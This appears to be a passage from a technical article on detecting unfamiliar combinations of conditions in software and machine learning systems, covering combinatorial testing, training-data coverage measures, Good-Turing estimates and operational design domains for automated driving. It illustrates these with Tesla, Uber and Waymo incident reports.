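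The limit on D² rises with the number of tests, so a region can miss a result that a doctor would want to see. A potassium level three standard deviations from the mean could be dangerous, but with 20 independent tests, the patient's results will usually still fall inside the region if the other 19 are ordinary.

Kutsal Mergen and Karahan suggest a simpler alternative: keep separate ranges but widen them from 1.96 to about 2.45 standard deviations either side of the mean. Physicians could read these as easily as the current ranges, and false alarms would fall to between 2 and 3% for two tests. But the wider ranges still form a box, and with a correlation of 0.8, it missed more than half of the people whom the ellipse flagged.

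## Counts of unseen combinations in software failures and test data

An ellipsoid for 20 blood tests is hard to estimate and interpret. A cruder approach is to sort each feature's values into a few categories, such as low, normal and high, and list the combinations that occur in the data. Software testers have long worked this way, and they have counted how many conditions it takes to make a program fail.

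A *t-way combination* is a specific set of values for t features, such as high speed and low pressure for t equal to 2. If there are k features with v values each, the number of t-way combinations is C(k, t) × vᵗ, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of k. For 20 features with five values each, this gives:

| Features combined (t) | Possible combinations | Combinations in one state | Minimum number of states to cover all |
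|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 190 | 25 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,140 | 125 |
| 6 | about 606 million | 38,760 | 15,625 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 1 | about 95 trillion |

Covering all pairs or triples is feasible because each state contains many of them. With three on/off switches, the four states off-off-off, off-on-on, on-off-on and on-on-off contain all 12 pairs of settings, because any two switches go through all four of their combinations. A set of tests that covers every combination of a given size is called a *covering array*. It can still miss larger combinations. In this example, the triple with all three switches on is unseen, although every pair in it has occurred.

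Real covering arrays are somewhat larger than the minimum. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that their size grows in proportion to vᵗ log k, so adding features requires few extra tests but raising t requires many. For ten features with four values each, 151 designed tests cover all triples, whereas random testing would take more than 900.

Numerical features need bins before we can count their combinations. If we divide the pump's speed and pressure ranges into five equal bins each, counting boundary values in the lower bin, the ten training states cover every bin but only 7 of the 25 pairs. The suspected leak falls in one of the 18 empty pairs, but so does an ordinary state at 2,250 rpm and 5.1 bar. With two bins per feature, the ordinary state is no longer flagged, but neither is the smaller leak at 2,450 rpm and 4.2 bar.

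### How many conditions make software fail

Testing all triples is most useful if few failures need more than three conditions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to examine whether this is the case in 1999. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) read 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server, and counted the conditions that triggered each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes, that failure has two conditions.

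In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data. They compared these with the earlier results and with recalls of medical devices. The 2010 guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei brings together six systems. Each figure is the share of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions:

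| System | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
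| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

In the first five systems, 32 to 83% of failures required at least two conditions to occur together, so a tester who tried each value only once could easily have missed them. A single condition can still be disastrous, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite the Ariane 5 software, which failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4. A range check based on Ariane 4 flights would have flagged that velocity.

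No failure in the table needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

The limit of six applies only to failures that people found and could explain. A failure that needs eight conditions would be rarer and harder to reproduce, so it may never have reached a bug database. Only 109 of 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions, and the errors in the collision avoidance software were planted. Some counts may also be too high, because web server reports often listed a whole configuration, including settings that may have been irrelevant.

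Many test sets do not cover even all pairs. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) reports that nearly 7,500 tests of NASA spacecraft software left some pairs untested. At the train manufacturer Bombardier, tests that engineers wrote by hand covered on average 79% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of 6-way combinations.

### Whether the limit holds for learned systems

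The way people write programs may explain why failures rarely need many conditions. Many bugs appear only when a program takes a particular branch, and few branches depend on many variables. In the avionics software that the 2010 guide examines, 74% of 7,685 branching expressions used one variable and 94% used at most two. A neural network has no hand-written branches, and its output can depend on all its inputs at once, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same limit.

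*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures by changing the picture, the wording, or both. The test used 1,500 questions, with five kinds of change to the picture, such as blur, and five to the wording, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 tests with a single change and 400 that changed both picture and wording.

Two Qwen models failed at least one test that combined changes on 26 to 29% of the questions for which they had passed all 40 single-change tests. One model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred or when the question contained a few misread characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so random variation explains few of them.

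If the kind and strength of each change are treated as four features, 25 joint tests cover every pair of values. Such test sets found only 53 to 57% of the affected questions. On average, an affected question failed fewer than ten of the 400 joint tests, so a test set that covers only pairs can easily miss all of those failures.

Average accuracy is easier to predict. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested image and text classifiers with one or two changes at a time, then trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four. The second model's estimates of average accuracy were off by less than 7%. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's result, in which less than 0.6% of joint tests failed but the failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions. Tests of small combinations may therefore give a good estimate of a learned system's failure rate without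 finding the inputs on which it fails.

### Combinations in deployment but not in training

*Set difference combinatorial coverage* compares two datasets. It is the share of t-way combinations in the deployment data that never occur in the training data:

SDCC = (number of distinct combinations in deployment but not in training) / (number of distinct combinations in deployment)

A value of 0 means that the training data contain every t-way combination found in deployment.

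Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, applies the measure to satellite images of northern and southern California, in which a model had to detect aeroplanes. Each image had 12 features with three bins each. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% were absent from the southern images, but only 2% of the southern pairs were absent from the northern images. A model trained on southern images did worse in the north, while one trained on northern images did equally well in the south. The southern set had about twice as many images, so having more images did not ensure coverage. But two transfers are too few to show a general rule.

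Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 rotated images at each of several angles. They described each image by four features:

- which digit it is;
- whether that digit has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do;
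- how much ink it contains, in four bins;
- its region, one of 25 squares on a two-dimensional map made by a second network that compresses images.

An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of values was absent from the upright images. Under a relaxed definition, every other image in the same region also counted as uncovered.

| Rotation | Covered images | Uncovered images | Covered, relaxed | Uncovered, relaxed |
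|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 96% | 92% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 55% | 39% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 31% | 26% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 14% | 18% |

At 45 degrees, the network correctly identified 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones. Under the relaxed definition, this gap was half as large, and at 90 degrees the network did better on the uncovered images. Knowing that an image comes from a region with some unfamiliar pairs is therefore much less informative than knowing that the image itself contains one.

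A monitor could not use the strict definition, because it depends on the correct answer. The digit is one of the features and determines another, whether there is a closed loop, so only one of the six pairs, ink and region, can be computed without knowing the digit. Suppose a rotated 7 falls in a region where the upright images are all 2s. The pair of "7" and that region is new, so the image counts as uncovered, and a network that has learned to associate the region with 2s will probably misclassify it for the same reason. Some of the gap between covered and uncovered images may therefore restate the network's errors.

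### A dispute over coverage measures

In 2019, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao criticised earlier measures that count combinations of activity inside a neural network. They argued that most possible combinations correspond to artificial inputs designed to fool the network, and few to natural ones. In their first experiments, a test set's coverage on these measures did not correlate with the number of natural inputs the network got wrong.

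Cody and colleagues reply that set difference coverage avoids the first problem by comparing two sets of natural data. They also say that their results "clearly falsify" the second finding. That claim goes too far, because they measured combinations of input features and labels, not combinations of activity inside the network.

Their evidence of a correlation is also weaker than it seems. The share of *training* pairs absent from the rotated images rose steadily as accuracy fell. But the share of rotated pairs absent from training, the measure defined above, stayed between 5 and 10% as rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees and accuracy fell from 95 to 17%. When they left out the region feature, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared.

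A later study, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), did not use labels as features. It split the test data from six datasets into correctly and incorrectly classified cases and measured how many of the training combinations were absent from each group. The groups usually differed, but the size of the difference depended strongly on the dataset.

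Group size may explain part of this difference. A larger group contains more of the training combinations because it has more cases, and an accurate classifier leaves few cases in the incorrect group. Cody and Freeman found that the difference tended to grow with accuracy, as would be expected if group size contributed to it.

### Operating envelopes

Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025), propose using the combinations in the training data to estimate a system's *operating envelope*, the conditions under which its performance is known. Their example records whether an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl each have hair, bear live young, and live in the woods or the ocean. The four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values. Hair without live birth is one of the two missing pairs, so a platypus would be outside the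 envelope even though each of its values appears in the data.

To find which missing pairs matter, Lanus and Freeman describe removing one combination at a time from the training data, training a new model, and comparing its performance on test cases with and without that combination. On satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the maximum camera angle affected neither. The method takes a lot of computation, since testing every pair for 20 features with five values each would mean training 4,750 models.

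They also point out that early versions of the measure count a combination as covered even if it occurs only once, whereas learning depends on how often the combination appears in the training data. Using these measures to monitor deployed systems is still a proposal.

### Good-Turing estimation

Set difference coverage requires deployment data. If new states will come from the same distribution as the training data, an engineer can estimate the probability of an unseen combination from the training data alone. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of combinations that occur exactly once among n states, the estimate is

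probability that the next state is new ≈ f₁/n

To see why, take one state out of the sample. Its combination is new to the other n − 1 states exactly if it occurred only once. So f₁/n is the share of training states that would have been new to the rest. For independent states, its expected value is

Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

where the sum runs over all combinations and p is the probability of each. This is exactly the probability that a fresh state is new to a sample of n − 1.

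If a detector flags every unseen combination, f₁/n also estimates its false alarm rate. With five bins per feature, five of the pump's ten states are alone in their pair of bins, so the estimate is 50%. It is 0% with two bins and 100% with 50. The estimate means little unless the bins reflect differences that matter for the machine's operation.

### The 95% "blind-spot mass"

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend this idea in *Blind-Spot Mass* to states that are rare in the training data. They measure the total probability of all states that occur fewer than τ times in training. With τ = 5, they report 94.9% for both wrist-sensor recordings of movement and hospital admissions. They conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning systems in use.

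The figure for the wrist sensors depends heavily on the choice of bins. Each state combines an activity, such as walking, with bins for the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. Pal and colleagues do not state how many bins they used. But 94.9% of the 1,674 recordings are in states with at most four recordings each, so there must be at least 397 such states.

They do give the bins for a public dataset of 1,533 recordings, where the finest division has 78 states. Even if each state held four recordings, that would be only 20% of the data. Finer bins can push the result towards 100% on any continuous data, so it is unsurprising that two datasets can give the same figure.

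Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good-Turing estimate, but they calculate their results from *plug-in frequencies*, which means using each state's share of the sample as its probability. This gives unseen states a probability of zero. If fₖ is the number of states that occur k times, the two estimates for τ = 5 are

plug-in: (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + 4f₄)/n

Good-Turing: (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + 4f₄ + 5f₅)/n

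For τ = 1, the plug-in estimate is always zero, however much is unseen. For τ = 5, the error is small. In the hospital data, 261 of 275 admissions (94.9%) have diagnoses that occur fewer than five times. Among the other 14 admissions, at most one diagnosis can occur exactly five times. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore between 94.9% and 96.7%, so using plug-in frequencies did not inflate the result.

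The hospital figure also doesn't measure combinations, because each state is the first four characters of the patient's main diagnosis code. A rare code is a rare value of a single feature, which a list of known values could detect. With only 275 admissions and so many possible diagnoses, most codes are bound to be rare.

A high blind-spot mass need not mean low accuracy. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as

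accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in common states + B × accuracy in rare states

where B is the blind-spot mass. This is true for any way of dividing up the data, and a large B lowers accuracy only if the model does worse in rare states. A model that has learned to recognise walking with the sensor tilted at 20 and 30 degrees will probably also recognise it at 25 degrees, even if that bin is empty.

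## Operating limits and incidents in automated driving

Makers of automated cars also sort conditions into categories, but they decide in advance which ones to allow instead of counting what their data contain. The allowed conditions make up the *operational design domain* (ODD). J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE, defines the ODD as the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to operate, including weather, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

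J3016 defines the term but does not list the conditions in detail. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published such a list in 2020 as PAS 1883. Its technical author, Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorts the conditions, called *attributes*, into three groups:

- Scenery, such as road types, lanes, slopes, junctions, tunnels and roadworks.
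- Environmental conditions, such as wind, rain, snow, fog, light and radio connections.
- Dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed.

Some attributes have suggested ranges, such as 7.6 to 50 mm per hour for heavy rain. Slopes are classified only as up, down or level, so a manufacturer that wants to rule out steep roads has to add a gradient limit.

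### Ruling out a combination

A manufacturer may want to allow heavy rain and steep roads, but not both at once. A checklist with one answer per attribute cannot express this. Khastgir acknowledges the problem and writes the same model specification twice, as a checklist and as sentences. Both versions allow motorways, but the sentences end with an exception: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

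| Document | What it provides | Can it rule out heavy rain on a steep road? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | a definition | it has no format for doing so |
| PAS 1883 (2020) | a list of attributes | yes in sentences, but not in a plain checklist |
| ISO 34503 (2023) | attributes and a format | yes, with a conditional statement |
| ASAM OpenODD (2025) | a format for computers | yes, with a rule that software can check |

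PAS 1883 let manufacturers choose whether to describe how attributes depend on each other. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), requires them to state such relationships in a set format. Its example is a car that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. In 2025 BSI turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard. The new version covers the grammar of these statements in more detail, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

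ASAM, which sets standards for vehicle development and testing, released OpenODD in April 2025. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM gives sample rules such as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". In the same notation, "UNSUITABLE Steep_slope WHEN rain.heavy" would rule out the combination above, once someone had defined a steep slope. Each rule is true or false for the current conditions, so a computer can check it while the car is driving.

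Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) listed the need to express combinations as an issue "identified, but not solved". Manufacturers can now exclude specific combinations, but they still have to think of each one first, because under the ISO standard everything inside a permitted zone belongs to the domain unless the manufacturer explicitly excludes it.

ASAM's concept paper recommends a stricter default, which forbids any attribute that the specification does not mention. This helps with single attributes. If the specification does not mention snow, the car is not allowed to drive in snow. But if the specification allows rain and slopes, the car is allowed to drive on a slope in the rain, even if nobody considered the two together.

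### What a monitor would pass

Khastgir also includes a real specification, from a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The rule for rain is "For rainfall, we allow [up to 10 mm/h]", and the other rules have the same form. The table compares some of them with conditions on an invented evening in the park.

| Attribute | Limit in the trial | Invented evening |
|---|---|---|
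| Wind | up to 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Rain | up to 10 mm/h | 10 mm/h |
| Light | day or night | night |
| Slope | up, down or level | down |
| Surface | wet road, shallow standing water | shallow standing water |
| Other road users | vulnerable road users, animals | a cyclist |

A monitor that checks one attribute at a time would accept this evening's conditions, which are a near gale and heavy rain by the bands in PAS 1883. Khastgir advises developers to consider such combinations and gives heavy rain with strong wind as an example, but the trial's specification contains no exceptions for them. It only sets a range for each attribute, and the evening's wind and rain are both within their ranges, near the limits.

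The vehicles may still have been safe in that combination of conditions. The designers may have tested it, and PAS 1883 allows a safety operator to do the monitoring during trials. The operator would probably notice that the weather had become very bad.

A manufacturer can also set operating limits so narrow that unseen combinations within them matter less. Shakeri (2024), in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, lists the conditions for switching on Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot: a German motorway in heavy traffic, at least two lanes, visible lane markings, no tunnels and a speed of up to 60 km/h. These limits exclude most junctions, pedestrians and high-speed crashes, and therefore many combinations of conditions, but they also mean that drivers can seldom use the system.

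### The case for and against lists

When a car's operating limits are written as a list, a city council can compare them with its streets item by item. ASAM gives an example in which the city has cyclists, fog and snow, and the car can handle none of them. A long set of conditional rules is harder to compare, and the council would learn almost nothing from a Mahalanobis distance. Engineers can also test each item on a list, and PAS 1883 required developers to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes they defined.

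Testing every item separately leaves most combinations untested. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the related argument that there may be so many kinds of rare situations that fixing each one after it appears hardly makes a car safer.

Suppose a fleet meets one dangerous surprise per 100,000 miles, and all kinds of surprise are equally common. If there are ten kinds, fixing five halves the rate. If there are 100,000 kinds, fixing five lowers the rate by 0.005%, and the next surprise will almost certainly be of a new kind.

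Koopman's argument applies to written exclusions as much as to checklists, since both cover only what someone has already thought of. If a few combinations cause most of the danger, writing rules for them will still help a lot. Finding out whether the danger is that concentrated requires measuring how often each kind of surprise occurs, which takes a great deal of driving.

### Checking combinations on the road

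Software can translate a written specification into logical formulas and have a solver check them against current conditions. This detects every listed exclusion if the car perceives the conditions correctly, but it passes any combination that nobody listed. Joint detectors such as nearest neighbours could flag some of those combinations, but they would also flag legitimate ones that were rare in the training data.

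None of these standards requires a joint detector. ISO requires the driving system or a human dispatcher to be able to compare current conditions with the specification, including any stated relationships between attributes, but its standard does not cover detailed monitoring requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system to recognise when it must hand control back to the driver, but the manufacturer declares which situations those are.

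In April 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, restricted how its cars operate when two conditions combine, flooding and a fast road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might have been too deep, slowed down and drove on. The report limits the defect to flooding on "higher speed roadways".

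On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places where flooding was more likely on faster roads. The restriction applied to all 3,791 affected vehicles while the company worked on a permanent remedy. It takes effect before a car reaches the water, so it does not depend on the car estimating the depth correctly. It probably also keeps cars off many roads that would have stayed dry.

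The report gives no cause for the car's decision. Waymo's training data may have contained too few examples of floods on fast roads, or an engineer may have chosen a poor rule for when to stop.

### Florida, 2016: a white truck and a bright sky

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla wrote afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the truck's white side against a brightly lit sky. On this account, the crash is a clear example of joint novelty, because white trucks and bright skies are both common and only their combination caused the failure.

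The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found instead, in its 2017 report, that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. If so, the truck's colour and the brightness of the sky may have made no difference. The investigators also found that either driver could have seen the other vehicle in time to act. They blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla's driver for relying too much on the automation.

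A later crash supports the NTSB's explanation. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a crossing truck in Delray Beach, also in Florida, and again the driver died. The crash happened at 6:17 a.m., about 25 minutes before sunrise, so there was no bright sky to hide the truck.

A check on a single attribute might have prevented the Williston crash. Autopilot was available on a road with cross traffic, and the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Tesla had let the driver use it outside the environment it was designed for. The board recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Nobody had enforced those conditions in this case, and doing so did not require a better measure of joint novelty.

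### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with a bicycle

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. Pedestrians, bicycles and dark roads are each familiar, but a person walking a bicycle across several lanes far from a crossing is much less so.

The NTSB's 2019 report gives this reading some support. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", as one might expect with an object that fits none of its categories well. The investigators also found that the designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing, which is a combination of two attributes, object type and location.

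But people cross roads away from crossings every day, so the combination was new only to the software. Three other design choices turned a difficult object into a fatal crash:

- Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier movements, so it could not work out that Herzberg was walking into the car's path.
- Once it recognised the danger, it held back from emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms.
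- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

At about 43 mph, the car would travel more than 100 metres in the 5.6 seconds available. Hard braking from that speed takes about 30 metres, so the car had enough time to stop for an object it could not classify. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture.

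A monitor for joint novelty might still have helped. An object label that keeps changing is a warning sign, and a cautious system could slow down without deciding what the object is. The evidence therefore suggests that an unfamiliar combination contributed to the incident but was not sufficient to cause it.

### Waymo's freeway closures, 2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed parts of freeways at least 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six of these incidents happened in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps. The other seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

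Waymo attributes the defect to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failing to recognise the roadworks, or both. In the first case, a car that can avoid hazards and respect cones gets the priorities wrong when it has to do both. Freeways, cones and hazards are each familiar, and the fault appears only when they occur together. This explanation fits the account of a passenger who told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as it approached merging lanes (The Washington Times, 2026).

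In the second, the car fails to recognise a closure. The Phoenix cases look like this, since, according to the report, the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Roadworks are a single attribute in PAS 1883, so a manufacturer could exclude them with one line in a checklist. But if the car's perception system records no roadworks, a monitor that relies on it will pass the state, whether it checks attributes one at a time or together. It is unclear from Waymo's wording how many of the 13 entries involve each fault.

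Waymo's cars kept entering freeway closures after the company made repairs. After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until its cars could better recognize closures, but the Bay Area entries followed within a month. It paused again, updated the software on every affected car by 29 June and resumed freeway trips. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a second recall, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

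By Koopman's argument, failures should recur after a fix if closures vary widely in their arrangement of cones, signs and traffic. Failures should also recur if the fix was inadequate even for ordinary closures. Comparing the entries before and after the update in detail could help separate the two explanations.

### What incident reports can establish

These reports show that automated cars sometimes fail in scenes made up of familiar parts, but not how often. Waymo's recall report gives the number of entries into closed lanes, but not the number of closures its cars handled correctly. Thirteen entries would be a failure rate of 1.3% if the cars met 1,000 closures in that time, or 0.013% if they met 100,000.

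The reports also do not reliably show which combination mattered, because people decide after the crash which details to describe. A scene with 20 attributes contains so many pairs and triples that some are bound to be rare, even on trips that end safely. An investigator who looks for an unusual pair will nearly always find one. Tesla's description of a white truck against a bright sky was plausible, but the crash at Delray Beach suggests that this was not the combination that mattered.

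In a fairer test, researchers would choose the attributes before looking at any failures, record them on every trip, and compare failure rates between rare and common combinations. Companies with large fleets already collect much of the data needed.
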